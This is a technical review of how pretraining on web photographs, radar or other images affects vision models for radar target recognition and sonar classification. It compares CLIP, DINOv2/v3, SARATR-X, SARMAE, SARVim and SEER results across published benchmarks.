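### Matching radar images to words

Some web-trained models can name things in a photograph without any training on the task. CLIP models can do this because their image and text networks are trained together to give a picture and its caption similar features. In *SARVLM*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works on radar, using 5,000 images and their captions. They checked whether the model ranked the correct caption for each image, and the correct image for each caption, among its top one, five or ten matches. They then averaged the success rates over the three cut-offs and both directions.

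Three CLIP models trained on web images scored between 0.21% and 0.49%, while guessing would give 0.11%. CLIP models trained further on aerial and satellite photographs scored between 0.28% and 0.61%. Ma and colleagues' models, which they trained on 1.4 million captions of radar images, scored between 25% and 31%.

Their models had an advantage because the training captions came largely from the same datasets and sentence templates as the test captions. CLIP models that other teams had trained on radar captions scored only 0.5% to 1.5%. Many images also show the same types of vehicle or ship, so a caption may fit several images even though only one counts as correct.

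Image features can be useful even when retrieval is near zero. When Ma and colleagues gave the largest of the three web-trained models the names of the ten MSTAR vehicles, the right name was among its top five 48.5% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. A linear layer trained on the same frozen image features reached 79.5% accuracy. The features distinguished the vehicles fairly well, but the model could not connect them to the right words. A radar-trained model from another team had three times its retrieval score but reached only 54.5% with a linear layer. The CLIP model further trained on overhead photographs reached 76.7%, so that training didn't help here either.

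### What adaptation changes

Inkawhich then adapted four of the backbones using increasingly computationally demanding methods. The table gives the average over the ten tasks for three of these backbones, and the number of weights trained for DINOv2.

| Method | Weights trained (millions) | Web-trained DINOv2 | SARATR-X | Radar-trained DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 29.5% | 43.2% | 61.6% |
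| Linear probe | 0.03 | 36.6% | 42.7% | 54.7% |
| Two-layer head | 1.24 | 47.5% | 56.8% | 63.8% |
| LoRA and two-layer head | 1.35 | 71.7% | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 87 | 70.5% | 75.1% | 74.4% |

Radar-trained DINOv2 leads the web-trained version by 32.1 points with nearest neighbours but only 1.8 points with LoRA. The web-trained version gains the most, 24.2 points, when LoRA replaces the two-layer head. LoRA trains about 110,000 extra weights inside the backbone, or 0.13% of its size, so web-trained features that looked almost useless for radar needed only a small adjustment to become competitive.

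SARATR-X, a radar model from the ATRNet-STAR team, was pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Its frozen features are mediocre, but it scores highest of the three after full fine-tuning, as expected from this kind of pretraining.

Differences of a few points in this table are not very reliable, because Inkawhich used the same learning rate and 100 passes for every method that involved training, from the linear probe to full fine-tuning. A rate that suits a new head can be too high for a pretrained transformer, which may be why full fine-tuning did slightly worse than LoRA on the web-trained DINOv2.

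The average also conceals large differences between tasks. In the next table, "frozen" means nearest neighbours.

| Change between training and test | Web-trained, frozen | Web-trained, LoRA | Radar-trained, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SOC-40) | 38.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| None (SOC-50) | 32.0% | 89.3% | 87.4% |
| Band | 30.5% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Polarisation | 25.6% | 87.7% | 84.5% |
| Depression angle | 11.5% | 45.6% | 44.1% |
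| Azimuth | 13.5% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Scene | 6.2% | 23.0% | 27.1% |
| MSTAR, 2° in depression angle | 64.5% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| MSTAR, 13° in depression angle | 52.4% | 84.8% | 95.7% |
| SAMPLE, simulated to measured | 20.6% | 58.8% | 67.9% |

On the seven ATRNet-STAR tasks, the web-trained DINOv2 averages 67.7% and the radar-trained one 67.4%. The radar-trained version's overall lead comes entirely from MSTAR and SAMPLE. One reason may be that its 110,000 pretraining images include SARSIM, a set of simulated vehicles designed to match the conditions in which MSTAR was collected.

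LoRA nearly solves the tests that change band or polarisation, but both versions still get most images wrong when the depression angle, azimuth or scene changes. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that started from pretrained weights. Its accuracy fell from 63.2% at a depression angle of 30° to 21.3% at 60°. In the azimuth test, it scored 36.6% on the sector that mirrors the training views and 19.9% on the sector directly opposite them, but only 13.5% and 10.6% on the two sectors beside the opposite one. Some unseen views probably resemble the training views because vehicles are roughly symmetrical, which would explain the higher scores.

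### A dataset where LoRA helped little

The gain from LoRA can be small. In *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models*, Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues (2026) tested a small DINOv3 on UNICORNv2, a set of heavily speckled radar images of ten classes of civilian vehicle in Dayton, Ohio. A linear layer on the frozen backbone scored 26.9%, and LoRA raised this to 29.8%, a difference of about 22 of the 770 test images.

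Hirsch and colleagues' training set had 455,635 images, far more than Inkawhich's, but 80% of them were sedans and only 353 were semi-trailer trucks. The test set had 77 vehicles of each class. Hirsch and colleagues sampled rare classes more often to compensate, but repeating a few hundred images adds no new views. They also used a learning rate 250 times lower than Inkawhich's. The data or the training settings may therefore have limited the results more than the pretrained weights did.

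Photographs did help when Hirsch and colleagues used them to guide the radar network's training. They ran ordinary aerial photographs of the same vehicle classes through a frozen DINOv3 and averaged the features for each class. During training, they pulled the radar network's features towards the average for the correct class. Accuracy rose to 33.3%, compared with 29.3% when they replaced the ten averages with evenly spaced artificial targets, so the gain seems to come from information in the photographs about which vehicles are alike. The method needs labelled photographs for training but only radar images in use. It still never identified a flatbed truck correctly.

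### How the number of labels changes the ranking

Adaptation requires labelled radar images, which are often scarce. Inkawhich repeated the SOC-40 task with 10 to 500 labelled images per vehicle type and averaged each result over ten random selections.

| Labels per type | Web-trained, two-layer head | Radar-trained, two-layer head | Web-trained, LoRA | Radar-trained, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
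| 10 | 12.2% | 21.6% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| 25 | 17.5% | 31.1% | 25.3% | 34.2% |
| 50 | 22.6% | 39.4% | 39.7% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 29.6% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| 250 | 40.0% | 62.3% | 82.7% | 79.6% |
| 500 | 48.6% | 72.5% | 91.8% | 90.1% |

With LoRA, the radar-trained DINOv2 is ahead up to 50 labels per type, and the web-trained one is slightly ahead from 100. A team with 400 labelled images of 40 vehicles would do better starting from the radar-trained weights, while a team with 4,000 has little reason to prefer them on this task. If the backbone has to stay frozen, perhaps because an aircraft's hardware can't support retraining, the radar-trained version is clearly better at every label count.

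Inkawhich does not explain why the web-trained version overtakes the other. Further training on a small, narrow set of images may have overwritten some features useful to LoRA, as Krones suspected when extra training on CT slices made a network worse on X-rays. But the lead is at most about three points, so the LoRA settings could also account for it.

With only ten labels per type, neither version is usable. LoRA improves the radar-trained network by just half a point, because 400 images are too few to learn how its features should change.

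### Unlabelled images from the benchmark

The highest scores in the study come from another version of DINOv2, whose radar pretraining also included the roughly 68,000 training images of SOC-40, without their labels. It averages 79.6% with nearest neighbours and 84.0% with LoRA, compared with 61.6% and 73.5% for the version pretrained without ATRNet-STAR images.

These scores are not a fair measure of how well the model handles new conditions. SOC-40's training images are a random 70% of the collection that supplies the test images for the other ATRNet-STAR tasks, so about 70% of the test images in the azimuth, depression-angle and scene tasks were probably in the pretraining set. Pretraining did not use their labels, but the model had learned to represent vehicles in woodland before the woodland test. Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 20.8% to 45.2% on the scene task and from 31.1% to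 59.7% on the azimuth task.

Inkawhich marks these results in his tables and defends them as transductive learning, which means adapting a model to the same unlabelled cases it will then classify. This can happen in practice, since a radar may have flown over an area for months and produced thousands of unlabelled images. The 84.0% is relevant to an operator with such images, but not to one deploying a model in a new area.

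Some of the improvement carries over to other data. The extra pretraining included no SAMPLE images, measured or simulated, but nearest-neighbour accuracy on the SAMPLE task rose from 59.5% to 72.9%. With LoRA, the average over the MSTAR and SAMPLE tasks rose by 4.1 points, compared with 13.3 points on the ATRNet-STAR tasks.

The few-label results are fairer than the azimuth and scene results because pretraining did not use SOC-40's test images. With ten labels per type, LoRA reached 51.7%, more than double the radar-trained version's 22.1% in the table above. But the pretraining set probably included another polarisation of the same view for most test images, so the gain would be smaller in a new area.

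Full fine-tuning lost much of the benefit, scoring 43.7% on the azimuth task, where LoRA scored 66.0%, and 33.9% on the scene task, where LoRA scored 47.6%. Training every weight on labelled images from one sector or one kind of ground probably overwrote some of what the model had learned from the others.

### The missing comparison with random weights

Inkawhich did not train any of the networks from random weights on the ten tasks, so his study can't show how much of the web-trained DINOv2's 71.7% is due to pretraining. SOC-40 has about 1,700 labelled images per vehicle type, and in the 2019 study of retinal photographs and chest X-rays, networks with random weights nearly caught up when they had enough labels.

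The LoRA result is indirect evidence that the web-trained weights were useful, because LoRA left almost all of the backbone unchanged. It would be surprising if such a small correction could get a random network to 98.6% on SOC-40. Training the same LoRA matrices on a random backbone, and comparing full fine-tuning from pretrained and random weights, would test this.

The 2023 paper compares networks trained from random weights with SAR-SimCLR, so it measures the value of radar pretraining. With five labelled images of each MSTAR vehicle, a two-layer head on the frozen radar features scored 59.2%, and the better of two networks trained from scratch scored 47.4%. With 25 images of each vehicle, or 250 in total, the scores were 90.6% and 84.5%, so the advantage of pretraining had roughly halved.

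HDANet, a network designed for radar, is the closest thing to a random-weight baseline on ATRNet-STAR. Liu and colleagues do not list it among the models that used pretrained weights. It scored 89.1% on SOC-40, well below the adapted DINOv2, but the two designs differ too much to attribute the gap to pretraining alone.

HDANet did better when the scene changed, scoring 33.6% compared with 23.0% for the web-trained DINOv2 with LoRA and 27.1% for the radar-trained one. The figures are not exactly comparable, because Liu and colleagues report overall accuracy and Inkawhich reports balanced accuracy. Inkawhich describes his radar-trained models as the best on every ATRNet-STAR task, but his table compares them only with SARATR-X. HDANet also learns to separate the vehicle from its background during training, and on this task that seems to have helped more than pretraining on either web images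 or radar.

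## ImageNet weights as a starting point for radar and sonar models

Inkawhich's experiments don't show how much a web-trained network's success on radar comes from training on photographs, because none of his networks started from random weights. Teams that pretrain models on hundreds of thousands of unlabelled radar images face a similar question earlier, when they choose the starting weights for that pretraining. Many start from ImageNet weights, an approach called continued pretraining. This takes almost no extra effort, but it is less clear that it still helps a team with a million radar images.

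### SARATR-X with and without ImageNet

The most direct test comes from the makers of SARATR-X, the radar model that scored highest after full fine-tuning in Inkawhich's main comparison. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SARATR-X*, pooled 186,660 radar images from 14 public datasets of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other targets. They compared backbones pretrained on ImageNet alone, on radar images alone, and on ImageNet followed by radar. In every case the network learned by filling in hidden patches. The team then froze each backbone and trained a small classifier to recognise 25 types of vehicle, ship and aircraft. These are the accuracies with five labelled images per type:

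| Network and what it reconstructs | ImageNet only | Radar only | ImageNet, then radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2, pixels | 47.2% | 52.7% | 54.7% |
| ViT, pixels | 50.7% | 54.1% | 65.8% |
| HiViT, pixels | 53.0% | 64.9% | 71.5% |
| HiViT, brightness ratios | not tested | 76.0% | 76.5% |

ViT is the standard vision transformer, and HiViT is a variant that starts with patches of only 4 × 4 pixels, which helps it preserve small targets.

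Pretraining on radar images alone worked better than pretraining on ImageNet alone for all three networks, although the radar set had only about a seventh as many images. Pretraining on ImageNet first and then on radar worked better still when the pretraining task was to reconstruct pixels. The ImageNet start added 2.0 points for the convolutional ConvNeXt-V2, 6.6 for HiViT and 11.7 for ViT. ViT's gain grew to 15.4 points with 20 labelled images per type. The transformers gained more from photographs than the convolutional network did, as in the comparison of five medical datasets.

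Li and colleagues explain the gain by looking at the distance between image patches that exchange information. When ViT learned from radar images alone, nearly all of its attention was long-range. Starting from ImageNet weights gave a wider mix of short and long distances, which should help with targets of different sizes.

The last row of the table complicates the case for ImageNet, because starting from ImageNet weights added only 0.5 points when HiViT reconstructed ratios of brightness instead of pixels. With ten labelled images per type, starting from ImageNet was 0.3 points worse than using radar alone, and with 20 it was 0.6 points better.

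### Why the reconstruction target matters

Reconstructing radar pixels is a poor exercise because much of each pixel's value is speckle, which the network cannot predict from the rest of the image. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SARATR-X-v2*, work out the cost. Suppose a hidden pixel has true brightness s and speckle n. If the network predicts ŷ, its squared error is

(ŷ − sn)²

Even a network that predicts s exactly has an average error of s²/L, where L is the number of looks. This error is largest in bright areas, where vehicles and ships tend to be, and it adds a random component to every training update.

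The brightness-ratio target avoids most of this. For each pixel, the computer takes the average brightness in the areas to the left and right (M_left and M_right) and above and below (M_top and M_bottom), and computes

G = √( log²(M_left / M_right) + log²(M_top / M_bottom) )

An edge between areas of brightness 10 and 20 gives the same value as one between 100 and 200 because the ratio is the same. Averaging the pixels on each side also suppresses speckle. The smallest window SARATR-X uses is 19 pixels wide, so each side contains 9 × 19 = 171 pixels. If the speckle in those pixels were independent, averaging them would cut its spread in a single-look image from 100% of the mean to about 8%. Neighbouring radar pixels are partly correlated, so the real reduction is smaller.

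Using ratios matters as much as using edges. Li and colleagues trained HiViT on radar images alone and varied what it had to reconstruct. With five images per type, its accuracy was 64.9% when it reconstructed pixels, 58.2% when it reconstructed an ordinary edge measure based on differences in brightness, and 75.1% when it reconstructed a version of that measure based on ratios.

Starting from ImageNet weights and using the ratio target therefore seem to address the same problem, which is speckle. Li and colleagues say that ImageNet weights protect the early stages of radar pretraining from speckle, but there is less to protect against when the target already removes most of it. The finished SARATR-X uses both, although their scores give little reason to think that it needed the ImageNet weights. The test used only frozen backbones, so a difference might still appear after fine-tuning.

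The successor, SARATR-X-v2, also starts from ImageNet weights. It uses about 320,000 radar images from 17 datasets and a different backbone, iTPN, which produces features at several scales. The network reconstructs a weighted mixture of six maps, one of local brightness and five of brightness ratios in windows from 7 to 35 pixels wide. Training sets the mixing weights, and the largest window gets about 90% of the total. SARATR-X-v2 had the best main score on 10 of 12 radar benchmarks and came second on the other two.

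The team's main ablation varied the backbone, the target and how the scales were combined, but kept the same starting weights. With a frozen backbone and one labelled image per type, changing the target from pixels to the mixture raised accuracy on MSTAR's ten vehicle types from 71.7% to 93.4%. On ship detection, where the team fine-tuned the backbone, the same change raised the score only from 68.3 to 69.4. The choice of target, like the choice of pretraining images, mattered much more when the backbone was frozen.

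The length of SARATR-X-v2's training is another reason to doubt that ImageNet contributed much to it. Krones found that starting from ImageNet weights had hardly any remaining benefit after a transformer had made 1,000 passes through 100,000 CT slices, or 100 million image viewings. SARATR-X-v2 made 1,200 passes through 320,000 radar images, nearly four times as many viewings. The networks and training targets differ, so only a second run from random weights would show how much effect the ImageNet start still had.

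### What SARMAE's "from scratch" comparison measures

For SARMAE, Liu and colleagues assembled a larger collection, SAR-1M, which has about 1.3 million radar images from 18 public datasets and about a million photographs of the same places. They pretrained a standard vision transformer in several ways and fine-tuned it on three tasks.

The first task, scored by accuracy, is to classify ships. The second is to find ships and draw boxes around them. Its score is mean average precision (mAP), which is 100 when the network finds every ship, raises no false alarms and draws accurate boxes. The third is to label every pixel by land type. Its score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the land types.

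| Pretraining | Ship classification | Ship detection | Land types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.40 | 64.00 | 60.28 |
| MillionAID, a set of overhead photographs | 80.16 | 63.60 | 62.29 |
| DINOv3, web images | 74.25 | 61.60 | 58.42 |
| SAR-1M, radar images only | 82.22 | 64.20 | 64.36 |
| The same with extra speckle | 86.80 | 64.40 | 65.15 |
| The same with extra speckle and paired photographs | 89.30 | 68.10 | 66.53 |

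Pretraining on SAR-1M beat pretraining on ImageNet by 6.8 points on ship classification and 4.1 points on land types. Its lead on ship detection was 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

Liu and colleagues describe the SAR-1M networks as pretrained "from scratch", but they state in a note to the same results that the networks began from ImageNet weights, and their description of the training matches the note. The fourth row therefore seems to show the effect of 300 further passes through radar images on a network that already has ImageNet weights. The gain is evidence for adding radar images, but it doesn't show that a team can do without photographs, because the comparison includes no network trained on SAR-1M from random weights.

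Pretraining on overhead photographs gave better results than pretraining on ImageNet on two of the three tasks, although satellite photographs had not helped in Inkawhich's vehicle tests. The land-type result makes sense because that task depends on the whole scene, but the gain on ships is harder to explain that way.

The last two rows change the pretraining method. In the fifth, Liu and colleagues added artificial speckle to each radar image and trained the network to restore the original, which helped most with ship classification. In the sixth, they also used the paired photographs. A frozen DINOv3 computed features for each photograph, and training pulled the radar network's features for each visible patch towards DINOv3's features for the same spot on the ground. The added loss for each patch was

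1 − cos(radar feature, photograph feature)

which is zero when the two features point in the same direction. This raised ship detection by 3.7 points, the largest improvement on that task.

DINOv3 was the worst starting point on these three tasks, but the features it extracted from the paired photographs improved every score. Hirsch and colleagues had a similar result with vehicles, using photographs to help guide a radar network's training. Photographs can therefore help a radar model even when weights trained on photographs are a poor starting point. However, the method needs photographs matched to the radar images, which an ImageNet checkpoint does not provide.

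### SARVim, a radar model trained without photographs

SARVim, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, starts from random weights. The team argues that radar researchers adopted ImageNet weights for reasons that no longer hold. Transformers train poorly on small datasets, and radar images used to be scarce, so researchers used ImageNet to make up for the shortage. Most of the pretrained networks available to download were also transformers, which encouraged people to keep using them.

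Wang and colleagues pooled 29 public datasets into MillionSAR, a collection of 1,066,055 radar images, which is close to the size of ImageNet. About half of the images come from datasets released since 2025. The collection is less varied than its size suggests, because the five largest datasets supply 74% of the images and the largest alone supplies more than a quarter.

The backbone is a Mamba network, which processes patches one after another and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Its compute therefore grows in proportion to the number of patches, while a transformer's grows with the square of that number. The team expected such a summary to be enough for many radar scenes, where a few bright targets stand out against a background that a few statistics can describe.

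SARVim also learns by filling in hidden patches, but Wang and colleagues changed which patches it hides. They give each patch a score for how strongly it departs from plain background:

score = 0.4b + 0.35m + 0.25k

Here b depends on the share of pixels brighter than 95% of the image, m on how far the brightest pixel stands above the average, and k on how lopsided the brightness distribution is. All three lie between 0 and 1 and are high for a patch containing part of a ship.

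The computer hides 75% of the patches, favouring those with high scores. Hiding patches at random would mostly remove open sea or fields, from which the network learns little about targets. When the computer hides part of a ship, the network has to infer the missing part from its surroundings.

SARVim does not reconstruct pixels. It predicts five maps for the hidden patches, three of which are the brightness ratios that SARATR-X uses. The fourth measures texture in a small window:

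T = log(1 + σ/μ)

where μ is the mean brightness and σ its standard deviation. In a uniform area, σ/μ is 1/√L, so T is about 0.69 for one look and 0.41 for four. A higher value means that the area contains something besides speckle. The fifth map marks bright scatterers and dark shadows. All five describe structure or local statistics, so the network doesn't have to guess the random value of each pixel.

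The ablations support these choices. Hiding patches at random lowered the scores for ship detection from 74.2 to 69.2 and for land-cover mapping from 47.7 to 44.2. Removing the texture and scatterer maps lowered ship detection to 72.2 and land-cover mapping to 45.8.

Wang and colleagues tested the masking, the targets, the network design and a component that amplifies bright patches, but they did not test starting from ImageNet weights. SARVim therefore shows that a radar model can do well without pretraining on photographs, but not whether that pretraining would have improved it.

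In one ablation, Wang and colleagues trained a standard vision transformer from random weights on MillionSAR, and it scored 70.3 on the ship-detection dataset SSDD. SARMAE, which has the same type of backbone but started from ImageNet weights, scored 68.1. SUMMIT, another vision transformer trained from random weights, scored 70.4 after training on about 570,000 radar images. An ImageNet start was evidently not necessary to reach this level, but the evidence is indirect because the three models differ in their training methods. On aircraft classification, SARMAE beat SUMMIT by 95.1% to 84.3%.

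### SARVim against SARATR-X-v2

SARVim and SARATR-X-v2 are among the strongest radar models, and they have six benchmarks in common. Of the two, only SARATR-X-v2 starts from ImageNet weights. Both models come in base and large sizes.

| Benchmark | SARVim base | SARATR-X-v2 base | SARVim large | SARATR-X-v2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARDet-100K, several kinds of target (mAP) | 64.2 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 68.7 |
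| SSDD, ships (mAP) | 74.2 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 71.8 |
| RSAR, targets in rotated boxes (mAP) | 44.7 | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.7 |
| MSTAR, five images per vehicle (accuracy) | 96.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 98.7 |
| AIR-PolSAR-Seg-2.0, land types (overlap) | 93.4 | 90.8 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| WHU-OPT-SAR, land types (overlap) | 47.7 | 46.1 | 47.8 | 47.1 |

Among base-size models, SARVim leads on seven of its eight benchmarks, including one for vehicle detection. On the eighth, aircraft classification, its frozen backbone scored 83.2%, while a fully fine-tuned SARMAE scored 95.1%.

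SARVim leads the base-size models on SARDet-100K by 0.8 points of mAP, which averages over several standards for how accurately a box must fit. But SARATR-X-v2 is ahead at the two standards that both teams report separately, by 92.5 to 90.0 at the looser one and 70.1 to 66.5 at the stricter one. Wang and colleagues took their rivals' scores from the original papers, and detection scores also depend on the part of the network that draws the boxes, which differs between SARMAE and SARATR-X-v2, for instance. A gap of less than a point between papers is therefore weak evidence about the starting weights.

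The large versions of SARVim and SARATR-X-v2 each lead on three of the six benchmarks, with SARATR-X-v2 ahead by 4.2 points on SARDet-100K. Making SARVim larger hardly helped, and its scores on ships and vehicles fell slightly. Making SARATR-X-v2 larger improved its scores on five benchmarks and left the sixth level.

ImageNet weights might explain part of this difference, since a larger network has more weights to train and a million radar images may not be enough to train them well from a random start. But the large models also differ in size. SARVim's has 168 million weights, while Wang and colleagues give 288 to 304 million for the other large backbones in their comparison. The two teams also used different designs, targets and radar images. Pretraining the large SARATR-X-v2 backbone on MillionSAR twice, once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights, would test the explanation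 more directly.

SAMBA, an earlier Mamba model with the same lead author as SARVim, did start from ImageNet, but comparing the two doesn't settle the question either. SAMBA scored 71.3 on SSDD and 59.7 on SARDet-100K, 2.9 and 4.5 points behind SARVim's base model. However, it has only 27 million weights and was trained on about 186,000 radar images, roughly a sixth as many as SARVim, so SARVim's lead could come entirely from its larger size and extra images.

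### When photographs beat radar on sonar images

The strongest evidence for starting from ImageNet weights comes from a September 2026 sonar study. Synthetic aperture sonar applies the principle of synthetic aperture radar to sound, so that an underwater vehicle can make detailed images of the seafloor. The images look much more like radar images or ultrasound scans than photographs, so one would expect pretraining on radar or ultrasound to work better than pretraining on ImageNet.

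Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, found otherwise. The task was to tell targets from harmless clutter, and they had 500,000 small sonar images from three places with different seafloor conditions. They balanced the data to about 18,500 images per place, then trained on two places and tested on the third, rotating through all three. This is a harder test than a random split because the training data includes no images from the test location.

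They compared four networks from up to four kinds of starting weights. The scores are average precision, which rewards a network for ranking targets above clutter:

| Network | Random | ImageNet | Radar | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.4 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 62.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 73.7 | 65.5 | not tested |
| ViT, base | 58.0 | 64.3 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| ViT, large | 54.0 | 63.0 | 55.6 | 51.9 |

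ImageNet was the best start for all four. Radar and ultrasound helped ResNet-50 considerably, but they made little difference to the base transformer.

Moore and colleagues suggest that ImageNet pretraining performed best because ImageNet is much larger and more varied than the other datasets, and because the vision community has put more work into ImageNet models. They add that radar pretraining might perform better if ImageNet lacked those advantages.

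Dataset size cannot explain the result for the transformers, because their radar weights came from SARMAE, which used about as many radar images as ImageNet has photographs. SARMAE had also started from ImageNet weights, so the comparison was between ImageNet alone and ImageNet followed by radar. On the base transformer, ImageNet followed by radar did no better than random weights. Long training on radar may have overwritten features useful for sonar.

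The type of pretraining may also have contributed. SARMAE's weights come from training a network to fill in hidden image patches, whereas the standard ImageNet weights that Moore and colleagues downloaded come from training on labeled images. Networks pretrained to fill in patches often need different fine-tuning settings to do well.

The team then compared random and ImageNet weights on 14 networks, and ImageNet weights gave higher average precision every time. The gains ranged from 0.1 points for a small HiViT to 58.9 for the base version of ConvNeXt. All seven convolutional networks gained more than ten points, but only one of the seven transformers did. On medical images, by contrast, Matsoukas and colleagues had found that transformers gained more.

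The largest gains are misleading because they mostly reflect failed training from random weights. Trained that way, the two ConvNeXt networks scored 19.4 and 19.7. About 7 in every 37 images showed a target, so random guessing would score about 19. These networks had learned almost nothing, though other settings might have helped. The small ViT's score on a second measure, F1, fell from 68.5 to 64.5 with ImageNet weights, although Moore and colleagues claim that ImageNet improved every network's F1.

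The order of the experiments favoured ImageNet too. The team chose the starting weights before tuning the methods that prevent overfitting, such as zooming and rotating the training images. Those methods raised the ImageNet networks' scores by a further 4 to 18 points. Networks with random weights might have gained more, since they had no other protection against overfitting.

Even with these reservations, the gain of 10 to 20 points in all five ResNet and ResNeXt networks gives an engineer with sonar images and no sonar-trained backbone good reason to start from ImageNet weights. The study did not include a backbone pretrained on sonar, so it can't show whether pretraining on photographs would work better than pretraining on sonar images.

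### Sidescan sonar and 129 training images

Sidescan sonar builds up an image from the echoes on either side of a moving vehicle. *Selection of pre-training datasets for sonar image classification*, a conference paper by Steiniger, Quinones Gonzalez and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center and Bremen's university of applied sciences, tested eight pretraining sets on a small network with three convolutional layers. The team had 129 training images and 1,486 test images in five classes: tyre, rock, cylinder, wreck and background.

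The network had an average F1 of 0.429 across the classes when trained from random weights. Pretraining on half of ImageNet's classes raised this only to 0.439. Pretraining on grayscale versions of the same photographs gave 0.379, and pretraining on radar images of ships gave 0.367, both lower than training from random weights. Pretraining on 7,129 ultrasound images from pregnancy scans gave the highest score, 0.491.

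The team had also measured how closely each pretraining set resembled the sonar images. The radar images were closest by one method, and ImageNet was closest by the other. Neither method ranked ultrasound closest, so these measures were a poor guide to which dataset would help.

In the journal version, Steiniger, Quinones Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) added five standard networks. A ResNet-101 trained from random weights had the best balanced accuracy, 0.394, compared with 0.350 from ImageNet weights. Only the vision transformer did better with ImageNet weights. The team also tried continued pretraining, further training the ImageNet-pretrained standard networks on one of the other datasets before fine-tuning them on sonar. No combination beat the ResNet-101 trained from random weights.

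This seems to contradict the larger sonar study, and is surprising because ImageNet usually helps most when training images are scarce. The training schedule may be responsible. In the conference paper, the small network made up to 400 passes through the sonar images and reached an F1 of 0.429 from random weights. In the journal version, every network made 20 passes at a learning rate 100 times lower, and the same small network scored below the 0.271 of the ResNet-101 with ImageNet weights. The journal networks had probably not finished learning, so their scores are weak evidence about which starting weights are best.

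## Whether larger, uncurated image collections solve the problem

The sonar team suspected that pretraining on ImageNet had worked better than pretraining on radar or ultrasound partly because ImageNet was larger and more varied. But ImageNet is small by current standards. Meta trained DINOv3 on about 1,300 times as many images, and hospitals and satellite operators hold unsorted, unlabelled archives. Pretraining on these collections has helped on some medical images, usually by about a point after fine-tuning, and has failed badly on others.

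### Web photographs and sensor archives

People who recommend in-the-wild data may mean either photographs collected from the web with little or no selection, or everything a hospital's scanners or a satellite has recorded.

Web collections are far larger than ImageNet and have no checked labels. They also cover subjects less evenly. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 photographs in each of its 1,000 classes, while a random sample of web images has many pictures of people and very few of any one rare object.

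An archive holds the right kind of image but usually much less variety. The CT slices in the Essen experiments, for instance, all came from one hospital. Nor is an archive a random sample of the population, since a doctor needs a reason to order a scan. The best-known model trained this way for eye disease is RETFound. According to Budimir, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models*, its makers trained one version on 904,170 colour photographs of the retina and another on 736,442 OCT scans, and started from a network already trained on ImageNet. (Radar researchers have mostly pooled public benchmark datasets, so even their million-image collections are not raw feeds.)

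### SEER and a billion random Instagram images

Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, tested pretraining on web images with almost no filtering. They drew one billion public Instagram images at random, excluding only those from the European Union, for legal reasons. A sample of ten million of these images came from 192 countries. Their largest SEER model, a convolutional network with 10 billion weights, was trained on each image once. They made it this large because a network with one billion weights had stopped improving after 32 million images in earlier work.

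SEER learned by a method called SwAV, which compares two altered copies of an image, s and t. The network turns them into features z_s and z_t. A separate step compares each copy with 16,000 learned reference points, or prototypes, and gives it a code q that records which prototypes it resembles. The network then has to predict each copy's code from the other copy's features:

loss = ℓ(z_t, q_s) + ℓ(z_s, q_t)

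ℓ(z, q) = −Σ_k q_k log[ exp(z · c_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z · c_j / τ) ]

Here c_k is the k-th prototype, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the network's prediction favors some prototypes over others. The prototypes work like classes, but need no human labels. The step that assigns codes spreads images fairly evenly over the prototypes, which suits a balanced dataset better than a random one. Balestriero and colleagues discuss unbalanced data as a case where self-supervised learning can fail.

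Goyal and colleagues report that SEER was more robust than models pretrained on ImageNet, but their tests used photographs. One test used 16,073 pictures of household objects from 289 homes in 54 countries. A network pretrained on ImageNet had the right label among its top five predictions for 48.3% of pictures from low-income homes and 77.9% from high-income ones. With SEER's pretraining, the same network design reached 59.5% and 86.0%. The team stresses that accuracy rose by a larger proportion in low-income homes, 23% against 10%. But the gap between the two groups narrowed only from 29.6 to 26.5 percentage points, and errors fell by 22% in low-income homes and 37% in high-income ones.

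Another test matched photographs of faces. When given a woman's face, a model trained with SwAV on ImageNet chose a woman's face from a second collection as the closest match 62.1% of the time. A model trained on Instagram images did so 86.7% of the time. Both models used the same training method and network design, so the difference came from the images. But the Instagram set was nearly 800 times as large and full of faces, so this test can't show how much of the gain came from more images and how much from more relevant ones. Most of the medical comparisons have the same problem.

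### How Meta selected the DINO images

Meta's later models learned from selected images, although they are often called "web-scale". For DINOv2, the researchers started with about 1.2 billion images from a web crawl and kept 142 million. They removed near-duplicates, computed features for the rest with an existing network, and retrieved the images closest to those in curated datasets, including ImageNet and a collection of landmarks. In their own comparison, training on a random sample of the same size from the same crawl gave worse results on most tests.

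DINOv3 started with about 17 billion Instagram images that had already passed the platform's moderation. It grouped these into clusters by their DINOv2 features, grouped the clusters into larger clusters, and sampled evenly across the hierarchy, which left 1.689 billion images. It also added images retrieved for their similarity to curated examples, as DINOv2 did, and some standard datasets, including ImageNet.

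| Collection | Images | Source | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | Flickr and search engines | People checked each label |
| SEER | 1 billion | Instagram | Random sample |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | Web crawl | Retrieval around curated images |
| DINOv3, web version | 1.689 billion | Instagram | Even sampling across clusters |
| DINOv3, satellite version | 493 million | Commercial satellite photographs | Random sample |

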